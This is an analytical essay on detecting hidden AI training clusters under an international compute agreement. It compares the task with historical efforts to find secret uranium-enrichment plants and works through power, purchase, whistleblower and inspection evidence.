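
The CIA wanted to know how much power reached three atomic sites in the Urals, because a plant's output of bomb material is proportional to the power it uses. Reeves added up what the lines and generators could deliver to each site. Separately, a group of economists estimated the region's generation and subtracted ordinary consumption, much as an inspector calculates a smelter's residual. Their managers doubted that either method would work.

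Reeves began with a long panel in the corner of the picture. A meter hid the part of the panel that showed the generators, but the arrangement of its transmission lines matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also reported that two 220 kV lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. Reeves used this information to identify several more panels. A British delegation had counted eight generators at South Urals in 1957 and five at another station. The panels showed eight and five dots in the expected places, so Reeves could use the dots to count generators at other stations.

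The atomic sites appeared as large substations with no city to serve. The Soviet press had described two 220 kV lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the picture showed only one arriving from the north. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a gaseous diffusion plant, instead of Sverdlovsk. The power station existed to supply the atomic sites, and a photograph from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the lines bypassed the nearest industrial city.

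By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. In April 1959, he estimated that the diffusion plant drew 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and a detailed study of the images suggested that his figure was about 10% too high, which would put the true load at about 910 MW.

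The check was another estimate from photographs, not a meter reading, and Lowenhaupt was celebrating a colleague's success in the CIA's own journal. But the U-2 images also showed substations much like those Reeves had deduced, including one outside the original picture, so he wasn't merely lucky. Some of the dots could have been either switches or transformers, and he avoided the mistake of assuming they were transformers, which would have given him a quick estimate of each substation's load. He relied on the lines and generators instead, and the dots turned out to be switches.

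The plant was also an unusually easy target. A CIA imagery report of 1961 put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW, so the plant's 910 MW was 14% of it. A 50 MW cluster in a province with an average load of 30,000 MW would be 0.2% of that load. Reeves also knew which site he was measuring. An error of 15% on the 800 MW smelter would be 120 MW, more than twice the load of a 50 MW cluster. Reeves took eight months to reach his answer, long enough for two 90-day training runs and most of a third.

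His choice of evidence does carry over. The censor could hide labels and readings, but the lines still had to run from real power stations to real loads, and Soviet journalists kept boasting about how many miles of line the country had built. A government that falsifies its electricity statistics faces the same difficulty, because everything else it has published about its grid can contradict them.

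### New machines inside a plant already measured

Knowing the plants' power use was not enough to determine how much enriched uranium they made. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes a 1965 American estimate that had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering Soviet diffusion plants but very uncertain ones for their efficiency. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, 910 MW gives 3.3 million SWU a year, but at 4,000 kWh, which the CIA later assumed for a less advanced plant, it gives 2 million. An inspector who knows an AI campus's energy use but not its number format would be even less certain how much computation it did.

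The Americans also missed the Soviet move to gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a fast rotor, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. It separates far more per stage than a diffusion barrier does and uses a small fraction of the electricity. According to Bukharin, the Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running by 1964. That year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large.

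The centrifuges were at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves had worked out. Producing a million SWU a year at 50 kWh per SWU, a typical figure for modern centrifuges, would have added 5.7 MW to a load of about 910 MW. Early machines probably used more, but even several times as much would have been well within his margin of error, so the old plant's load in effect hid the new plant.

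The Americans also had a human source. Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that US agents intercepted the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe in 1956, after his release from the Soviet centrifuge project, and persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. He later patented the design in the West. Bukharin quotes the Soviet Union's chief centrifuge designer as saying that officials chose not to protest so that foreigners would keep thinking the country relied on diffusion.

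### Lanzhou's missing transformers

China built a diffusion plant at Lanzhou with Soviet help. Aerial photographs from 1959 showed a nearly finished building with no power supply, according to the US intelligence community's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). By June 1963 there was a substation and an apparently complete line from a thermal power station, but only two of a probable 38 transformers stood beside the building. The hydroelectric station meant to supply the plant was unfinished. The building also had at most half the floor area that analysts thought necessary to make weapons-grade uranium. They concluded that China could not make any there before 1966, and probably not before 1968.

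On 16 October 1964, China tested a bomb made with uranium-235. American analysts had expected plutonium. In *The Chinese Test*, written two and a half weeks later, the State Department's intelligence chief, Hughes (1964), reviewed where the uranium could have come from. The Lanzhou plant had looked complete from the outside in photographs from September 1963, but analysts judged that it was not yet running. Even if it had started soon afterwards, a year seemed barely long enough to enrich the uranium for the bomb.

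Hughes also considered a second diffusion plant somewhere else in China. He could not rule one out from the photographs, but it would have needed about 100 MW, which was hard to reconcile with what analysts knew about the Chinese grid. An electromagnetic plant, which separates isotopes with magnets, was a better possibility and "could go undetected". By 24 November, DIA's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce U-235 and Nuclear Weapons* (1964) leaned towards Lanzhou, though the plant still seemed to have too few stages.

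*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) confirms that Lanzhou had made the uranium. The grid evidence was therefore correct about a second plant but misleading about Lanzhou. The count of two transformers out of 38 came from a single day in June, and the plant looked ready three months later. An inspector who finds an old factory's substation half empty should likewise expect that observation to go out of date quickly. The analysts' mistake about floor area was unrelated to electricity, but it gave them another reason to trust the late date.

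Hughes's argument about the grid would be much weaker today. China generated roughly 68 TWh in 1965, an average of 7,700 MW, so a 100 MW plant would have taken 1.3% of the country's power. China's average load is now about 145 times as large, so 1.3% of it would be 14,500 MW.

### Argentina's ten megawatts

On 18 November 1983, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced that his country could enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. Work had begun in 1978, after the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium. The main plant was under construction at Pilcaniyeu, about 60 km from the town of Bariloche in Patagonia.

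The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) says there was no sign before the announcement that Argentina was seriously considering such a plant, but TIME's *Argentina* reported that American experts had been "warily expecting" the announcement. The CIA's *Argentina* (1985) partly reconciles these accounts by mentioning that a "secret nuclear facility" at Pilcaniyeu had been known since 1981. Some outsiders evidently knew of the secret site, but the CIA had not recognised it as an enrichment plant.

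The plant would have been hard to find from its electricity use. The CIA calculated that it would need 9.5 MW when finished, assuming 4,000 kWh per SWU and a capacity of 15,000 to 20,000 SWU a year. In 1983 only a pilot operation was working, so the actual load must have been smaller. Two generating plants on the site could supply 8.5 MW, so even the finished plant would have needed only about 1 MW from the grid. If the generators burned diesel at 40% efficiency, running them at full power would have taken about 43 tonnes of fuel a day, or about two lorry loads.

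The same 9.5 MW would run about 7,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in seven weeks. Pilcaniyeu is therefore the closest of the enrichment cases to a small cluster with its own generators at a remote site. Argentina also bought equipment from Western Europe through dummy companies, and export records might have exposed the project sooner than its power supply did.

### Tarmiya's buried cables

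Iraq's programme, which used electromagnetic separation, should have been easier to find. In this process, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ions follow a tighter curve. The United States used it in the Second World War and then dropped it. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies assumed that they would detect any new attempt early because it needed so much equipment and energy. Many experts also thought that nobody would bother with it.

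Davis and Kay, who both took part in the United Nations inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* why electromagnetic separation suited Iraq. The country had large hydroelectric plants standing idle much of the time, and laboratories could buy the necessary materials and components without export controls. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq had built a hall of about 80 by 120 metres for 70 separators. Two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of 1 MW each.

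The power supply was mostly out of sight. A 30 kV underground line ran from a large substation several kilometres away to a 175 MW substation on the site, and more buried cables distributed the power from there. The Federation of American Scientists gives 150 MW for the distant substation and describes the site as having no visible electrical capacity. Carrying 175 MW at 30 kV takes about 3,400 amperes. If each buried circuit carried 500 amperes, the line must have consisted of about seven circuits, or the supply was not yet complete. The trench would have left a visible scar for a time, but an analyst would have noticed it only by looking for it.

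Tarmiya also lacked the multiple fences and air defences expected around a nuclear weapons plant. Inspectors later learned that the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so the site had not needed them.

Even a perfect measurement of the site's load might have misled an analyst. Iraq began installing separators in January 1990 and had eight running when the bombing started a year later. If the load grew in proportion, those eight drew about 20 MW of the 175 MW available. The installed capacity was a better guide to Iraq's plans than its consumption would have been, and the same would be true of a half-filled data centre.

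During the war, American analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. A US plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out of it. This persuaded the Americans that the site mattered, and they destroyed it, still without knowing what it was.

The first inspectors, in May 1991, found no sign of centrifuges or missiles. The power supply then became useful evidence because it suited electromagnetic separation, as did the layout of the hall and the adjoining chemical buildings. During the same visit, a defector who said he was an electrical engineer on the project gave an account that helped explain the site. In June, inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying the separators' magnets into the desert, while Iraqi security men fired on them.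 Under pressure from the United Nations, Iraq admitted the programme.

### A plant that runs on a diesel generator

At 50 kWh per SWU, a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year draws an average of 29 kW, one forty-eighth of what a diffusion plant of the same capacity needs. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare compares such a plant to an ordinary office building of the same size, about 2,300 square metres. The comparison is fair if the office uses 140 kWh per square metre a year, because it then draws an average of 37 kW.

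Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, argues that this ended the usefulness of the old warning signs. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and need a few dozen technicians. In 2014 he estimated that it could cost as little as $20 million. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He therefore wants governments to rely less on restricting technology. In the abstract of his paper, reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, he calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult".

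Habib, in the journal *Science & Global Security*, examined another signal, the radio waves that centrifuge motors emit. The range at which an instrument can detect them depends on the number of centrifuges and the electrical noise at the site, so an electrically noisy factory would again make good cover.

Iran's two best-known enrichment sites became public in other ways. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it described as a fuel factory. Private analysts then matched the description to satellite images of large underground halls and identified a probable centrifuge plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Western intelligence agencies may already have known about the site.

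The Fordow enrichment plant is inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had written to the IAEA about a new plant. American officials said that Iran had learned the plant was no longer secret, and that U.S. agencies had been following the project for years. They did not disclose all their sources, so evidence from electricity use may have contributed to the discovery.

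Electricity use can't have been a strong clue to Iran's enrichment plants, and excavating the halls was far more visible than supplying them with power. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow and about 50,000 at Natanz. If each produced one SWU a year at 50 kWh, Fordow would need 17 kW and Natanz 290 kW. Iran's early machines were inefficient, but even at five times that consumption, the plants would need only 86 kW and 1.4 MW, plus lighting and ventilation.

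### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table sets the enrichment plants beside a training run of 10^26 operations.

| Site | Method | Load | What exposed its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, 1959 | Diffusion | About 910 MW | Already suspected; the grid gave its size |
| Tarmiya, 1991 | Electromagnetic | 175 MW supply, perhaps 20 MW used | Inspectors and a defector |
| Lanzhou, 1964 | Diffusion | Perhaps 100 MW | Photographs of the building |
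| Pilcaniyeu, as planned | Diffusion | 9.5 MW | Argentina's announcement |
| Natanz, as planned | Centrifuge | 0.3 to 1.4 MW | Exiles and satellite images |
| Fordow, as planned | Centrifuge | 0.02 to 0.09 MW | Intelligence agencies |
| Hidden 90-day training run | H100s | 50 MW | Not applicable |

Training resembles enrichment in that the equipment runs day and night and the work done is roughly proportional to the energy used. Both also share grids with ordinary industry, so analysts must subtract a host load they know imperfectly. But electricity data alone exposed none of these plants. It indicated the size of one known plant, provided evidence against the existence of a second plant in China, and helped inspectors interpret a hall they were already visiting. Analysts will probably use it in much the same way for AI, to test suspicions raised by other evidence.

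Kemp's argument does not yet apply to large training runs, because a 50 MW cluster draws about 1,700 times as much power as the 29 kW centrifuge plant. It applies much better to the smallest illegal clusters, since 16 H100s, the number Scher and colleagues' draft allows outside monitoring, draw 22 kW.

The larger clusters could move in the same direction, though more gradually. By Dylan Patel's figures, one new generation of chips reduces the power for a given run by a factor of 1.35 to 2. Matching the 48-fold drop from diffusion to centrifuges would take six to thirteen generations at that rate. Better training methods could shorten this greatly. If chips halve the energy per operation every two years, and better methods halve the operations needed for the same capability every year, a model that takes 50 MW to train now would take about 1 MW in less than four years. An agreement that kept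 its limit at 10^26 operations would no longer cover that model.

Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from a European foundry as rough castings to hide their purpose, then finished them at home. Kemp argues that nearly any state can now make basic centrifuges without foreign help. Every state needs foreign help to make advanced AI chips, so tracking the supply should work better for AI than it did for enrichment.

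One advantage for someone hiding a training cluster is that buying AI chips is normal. The special fittings on the machine tools Iraq bought for centrifuge work left inspectors in little doubt about the tools' intended use. But a server full of H100s looks the same whether its owner plans to train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

**Satellites.** The American estimate of 1963 compared photographs of Lanzhou from 1959 and 1963. Commercial satellites can now photograph a suspected site every few days, which would show 38 transformers arriving. They would help less with a finished hall in an existing factory. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet centre producing bomb material but often could not tell what was happening inside the buildings. Some facilities without distinctive features seem to have escaped notice. Concealers also adapt.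 In 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, asked to move a plutonium plant beside a lake because steam from cooling towers would have revealed it.

Iraq's programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and one defector badly damaged its secrecy. A 50 MW cluster might need only about a hundred people on site once it is running, which is closer to Kemp's centrifuge plant than to Tarmiya. Fewer people could report it, although the builders and the suppliers of transformers and cooling equipment would also know something. Natanz became public before it had enriched any uranium, because it took years to build. A concealer who already has the chips and a suitable hall could finish a training run within months and copy the model elsewhere before an informant's report led to an inspection.

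## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to inspect

Inspectors who can't wait for an informant have to choose which sites to visit on weaker evidence. They can work in this order:

1. Estimate how many chips nobody can account for.
2. List the sites that could power and cool them.
3. Compare each site's electricity use with what its declared activity should need.
4. Look for signs that don't depend on the same records.
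5. Request access to the sites that still look suspicious.

### How many chips are missing

A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ledger of chip ownership, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, the ledger assigns 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw 1,350 MW and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just over three days.

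That gap of a million is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the holdings of "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole gap, and it is unclear whether the 20.2 million includes it. The ledger's "chips" are probably H100-equivalents too, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The total also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

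Epoch AI records who owns chips but not where they are, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the customer using them. A government could order a company with accurate accounts to lend it 37,000 chips, or 0.24% of the 15.7 million. The missing million is therefore a reasonable limit for a firm acting without government help, but not for a state.

Smuggling explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centres, hidden from the American government but not from the Chinese one.

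Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Sites near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. At 1.35 kW per chip, the range is 14 to 135 MW, so a 50 MW cluster is well inside it and a 150 MW cluster, with 111,000 H100s, is just above it.

This is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment is under-investigated, and their figure of 10,000 is based only on Clymer's classifier. They left out consumer graphics cards and did not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's searches. They also considered only technical feasibility, so a legal or political obstacle could stop a check that would otherwise work. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers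 can.

### Which sites to test

A site belongs on the list if it could power and cool the cluster without conspicuous new construction. Smelters, steelworks, large bases and data-centre campuses qualify. So do closed plants with a live substation and plants with their own generators. Teague and colleagues would add mines and other excavated cavities, because a builder could pass off the construction as mining and technicians could reach the chips much more easily than on the seabed.

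How far down the list inspectors need to go depends on how many chips are missing. If 37,000 are missing, a factory with a 10 MW connection can't power them all, so inspectors can leave it out unless they suspect the cluster is split across several sites. Suppose 1,000 sites remain and one of them hides a cluster.

### One alarm among a thousand sites

Suppose the comparison of electricity with output detects a cluster 95% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of sites without one. That 5% includes sites where unreported production, illegal steelmaking or bad meters cause large residuals, so it is higher than might be expected from a test that requires a residual of three times the uncertainty.

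The test will flag about 50 of the 999 innocent sites and probably the guilty one, so a flagged site is guilty only about 2% of the time. Further tests help a great deal if their errors are independent:

| Tests that flag the site | Innocent sites left | Chance that the guilty site is left | Chance that a remaining site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 90% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 86% | 87% |

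The calculation is easier to repeat with odds:

*Odds after an alarm = odds before × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate*

The odds start at 1 to 999, and each alarm multiplies them by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. A clean result multiplies them by 5 ÷ 95, so it cancels one alarm from an equally accurate test. An analyst who reports three alarms but leaves out two clean results overstates the odds by a factor of 361.

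The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If the chance that any of the 1,000 sites hides a cluster is only one in ten, three alarms raise the probability to 41%, not 87%. Those lower starting odds should apply to a country that can account for nearly all its chips.

### Evidence that fails together

The multiplication is wrong if the tests share a cause of error. Suppose a smelter's meter reading matches its declared tonnage, and the substation's record matches the meter. These two results aren't independent, because a government that falsifies the tonnage has good reason to falsify the meter records to match, and can have the same officials do both.

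If the tests were independent, both would miss a cluster only once in 400 cases. But if there is a 50% chance that officials have competently falsified both sets of records, both tests will miss the cluster at least half the time. A second clean result then adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

False alarms can also share a cause. A smelter that hides part of its output from the tax office will appear to use too much electricity and alumina per tonne. Suppose half the sites without a hidden cluster that fail one test also fail the other for the same reason. Then a site that fails both is hiding a cluster only 3.5% of the time, compared with 27% if false alarms were independent.

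Satellite images and power monitoring can both fail for the same reason when a cluster is at a smelter, because the smelter's halls hide the building and its load hides the cluster's load. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two checks as independent, which is sensible for a warehouse, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Baker and colleagues likewise count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of six "largely independent" layers of verification. All three get weaker if the host chooses a small and loyal crew, although intercepted communications would be less affected.

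One way to avoid double counting is to group the evidence by who could have falsified it. A ministry's meter readings, production figures and grid statistics count as one piece of evidence. A sealed meter owned by the inspectors, a foreign exporter's shipping records, a commercial thermal image and an informant would count as four more.

### Equipment purchases

Purchase records are valuable because people outside the host country keep many of them. In March 2026, American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers, Fortune (2026) reports. According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the company ordering the servers did not have the capacity to store or use them all. An inspector can apply the same check to any large buyer. If a buyer has bought 37,000 H100s but has no 50 MW power supply, it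 must be keeping them somewhere else.

Stock counts can also reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at its sites. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed that may have ties to China, but nobody has proved that the missing chips went there.

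Customs data offers a check that one government can't easily defeat, because officials in two countries would have to coordinate their figures to hide a mismatch. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Purchase records still miss a lot of diversion. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A visit by the manufacturer doesn't rule out diversion either. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

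Chip smuggling into China may also be easier to study than purchases for a hidden cluster. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can count them. Someone supplying a secret cluster would have no reason to advertise, and a concealer who bought chips legally before the agreement would leave no suspicious chip purchase. In that case, inspectors would do better to look for orders of transformers, cooling equipment and spare parts. A cluster of 37,000 chips would have about 1,600 interruptions in 90 days at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run, and some would require new hardware. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, which makes repairs harder.

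### Staff and whistleblowers

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them closer to ready than most other methods. Interviews may expose contradictions between employees' accounts. Intelligence agencies can act without the host's consent, but other countries may be unable to verify what the agencies report.

The chance that someone reports the cluster depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. With 100 people on site, the chance of at least one report during a 90-day run is 22%. If 300 people spent a year building the site, the chance of at least one report during construction is 95%. These figures are illustrative and assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely at a base where everyone faces the same penalties.

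Inspectors can also watch where AI researchers work, a measure that Koopmanschap and Barten found in two of the eight proposals they reviewed. Specialists who suddenly stop publishing as a group might be training a forbidden model, but they might equally be working on a secret project that is legal. This evidence is therefore useful mainly for deciding whom to interview.

### The same 150 MW at three sites

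The table compares a 150 MW cluster at the 800 MW smelter, at a base that normally draws 40 MW, and on a campus that uses 430 MW of its 1,000 MW connection.

| Check | Smelter | Base | Campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter against expected load | Works if output is known; limit 68 MW | Works; limit 8 MW for one day | Barely works for added chips (limit 130 MW); fails for reassigned ones |
| Materials and products | Works; alumina and metal don't match the electricity | Nothing to weigh | Nothing to weigh |
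| Capacity of the power lines | May work if smelting continues in full | Works at most bases | Fails; 570 MW spare |
| Fuel, if the site makes its own power | Barely works; limit 130 MW | Works, except for a reactor | Weak; gas turbines are normal there |
| Training rhythm on a fast meter | Probably works, but untested | Works unless batteries smooth the load | Finds training, but not whether it is legal |
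| Cooling equipment and heat | Weak if the cluster uses existing halls | Works unless the equipment is hidden | Fails |
| Purchases | Works; a smelter has little use for servers | Weak; military orders are often secret | Fails; such orders are normal |
| Staff and informants | Useful; many workers without clearances | Weak | Useful, but few may know what each chip does |
| Inspection | Visit the halls | Managed access | Test a random sample of chips |

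At the smelter, the residual is useful only if the inspector trusts the tonnage, so the inspector should next check alumina records from a supplier outside the host's control. A thermal image of a potline that is supposed to be working would add a third kind of evidence.

A 150 MW cluster is easiest to notice at the base, but it is also hardest to identify there. A sealed meter, a new power line and rows of chillers could all trigger an alarm, but a legal military supercomputer would trigger the same alarms. Together they show only that the base has a large new load, so the inspector should not count them as three independent signs of forbidden training.

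Most of the outside checks are a waste of time on the campus. If the operator reassigns 150 MW of the 430 MW in use, that involves about 35% of the working chips. A random sample of ten chips, kept secret from the operator, then has a 99% chance of including at least one reassigned chip. Inspectors with a right to test chips should go straight to testing them.

### When to request access

Inspectors shouldn't wait for near-certainty. If they require two alarms before visiting a site, they would visit three or four of the 1,000 sites and have a 90% chance of including the one hiding the cluster. Requiring a third alarm would avoid two or three of those visits but lower that chance to 86%, and the extra testing time might let the training run finish.

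The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs:

*Request access if the chance of guilt > C ÷ (C + B)*

Here *C* is the cost of a needless inspection and *B* is the benefit of catching a cluster. If *B* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is about 5%. One alarm gives a probability of only 2%, which is too low to justify an inspection, but two independent alarms raise it to 27%, which is high enough. *C* is larger for a base than for a smelter because an inspection could expose more secrets. Even if *B* is only three times *C*, the threshold is 25%, and the 27% from two alarms just exceeds it.

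The host may refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation itself, or presume that it indicates one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a guilty host would rather argue about access than allow the inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violator, which matters at least as much as detection.

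### Dividing the cluster among small sites

A concealer can avoid many of these checks by splitting the cluster into sites below 10 MW, the size at which Clymer's classifier failed.

The difficulty is that the updates chips normally exchange after every batch are far too large for an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over a 60-megabit connection would take 5,000 years.

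A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. They can also compress the changes before sending them. A 2026 run called Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

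The copies drift apart between averages, so some of the computing is wasted. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. Its simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. Both figures fit the same rule:

*Extra computing factor = number of sites^0.195*

| Cluster at one site | Divided among | Total load | Load per site | H100s needed |
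|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW, 37,000 H100s | 8 sites | 75 MW | 9.4 MW | 56,000 |
| 150 MW, 111,000 H100s | 32 sites | 295 MW | 9.2 MW | 219,000 |

For the smaller cluster, the additional chips would cost about $580 million at the price in Scher and colleagues' draft. The concealer could instead keep the original 37,000 chips, divide them among eight sites of about 6 MW each, and train for 135 days rather than 90.

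The true loss could be quite different. In Rahman's model, the factor is 1.7 for seven sites and 2.7 for 34 sites with slow connections, but only 1.2 for 16 sites with connections ten times as fast. He assumed 16 chips per site. A site with 7,000 chips finishes its batches more than 400 times as fast, so it would need a much faster connection to synchronise as often. These estimates also extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than the 10^26 run.

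Rahman is mainly concerned about much smaller sites. He calculates that two sites with 16 H100s each could pass 10^24 operations within two years for $1.6 million. That would break the main limit in Scher and colleagues' draft without exceeding its limit on unmonitored chips at either site. He calculates that reaching 10^25 operations would take 34 sites with 16 newer chips each and cost $31 million.

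Very small sites work badly for larger runs. In Rahman's model, a developer would need 4,706 of them, costing $3.8 billion, to reach 10^26 operations. The trained model would be no better than one from a well-planned central run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, because the sites have so little memory that the developer must train too small a model for too long. A site with 7,000 chips does not have this problem, so sites just below 10 MW are probably the better choice for a developer hiding a large run.

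**What the concealer gains.** A 9.4 MW site adds about 1% to the 800 MW smelter's load, far below its 68 MW detection limit. But over 90 days, the same load would stand out at the 40 MW base. It would also be noticeable at a steelworks during a stoppage, raising the draw from an expected 5 MW to over 14 MW. If inspectors had to consider 10,000 sites, eight of them hiding a cluster, the starting odds for each site would be close to the earlier one in 1,000. But the first test would flag 500 sites without a cluster, and 25 of those would remain after the second.

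Dividing the cluster among sites also weakens the test for training rhythm. A fast meter can still detect the rhythm at each site, but the sites no longer share a second-to-second rhythm that would link them. In one training run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that a developer could lengthen the interval to disguise the pattern.

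The study suggests that investigators might still link sites by the volume and destinations of their internet traffic if cloud companies shared data. Rahman is more pessimistic, because developers can encrypt traffic, vary its timing and route it through intermediaries. But sites with thousands of chips would send more data than the ones he modelled, and an order for a dedicated fibre line could also attract attention.

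Splitting a training run across more sites makes it more likely that inspectors will find one. Each site needs a building, a power supply and people to repair the chips, and any of these could expose it. If each site has a 10% chance of exposure during the run, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 57% with eight sites and 97% with 32. One discovery could lead to the others through shared suppliers or staff. Rahman warns that it may be hard to prove a site belongs to a larger run, but inspectors wouldn't need to prove it if the agreement already forbids 7,000 unregistered chips in one place.

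It is uncertain how long this trade-off will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that distributed training will make large runs physically undetectable within a decade. Epoch AI expects training over the internet to stay behind the largest centralised runs this decade, but mainly because independent developers won't be able to gather enough chips. A state that already owns the chips wouldn't face that obstacle.

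Rahman considers chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections the best countermeasures, and recommends that registration rules cover memory as well as computing speed. Registries become more useful when a concealer divides a cluster, because the concealer then needs more chips or more time to make up for the lost efficiency. To match the 150 MW cluster in 90 days, the concealer would have to keep 219,000 H100s off the register instead of 111,000.
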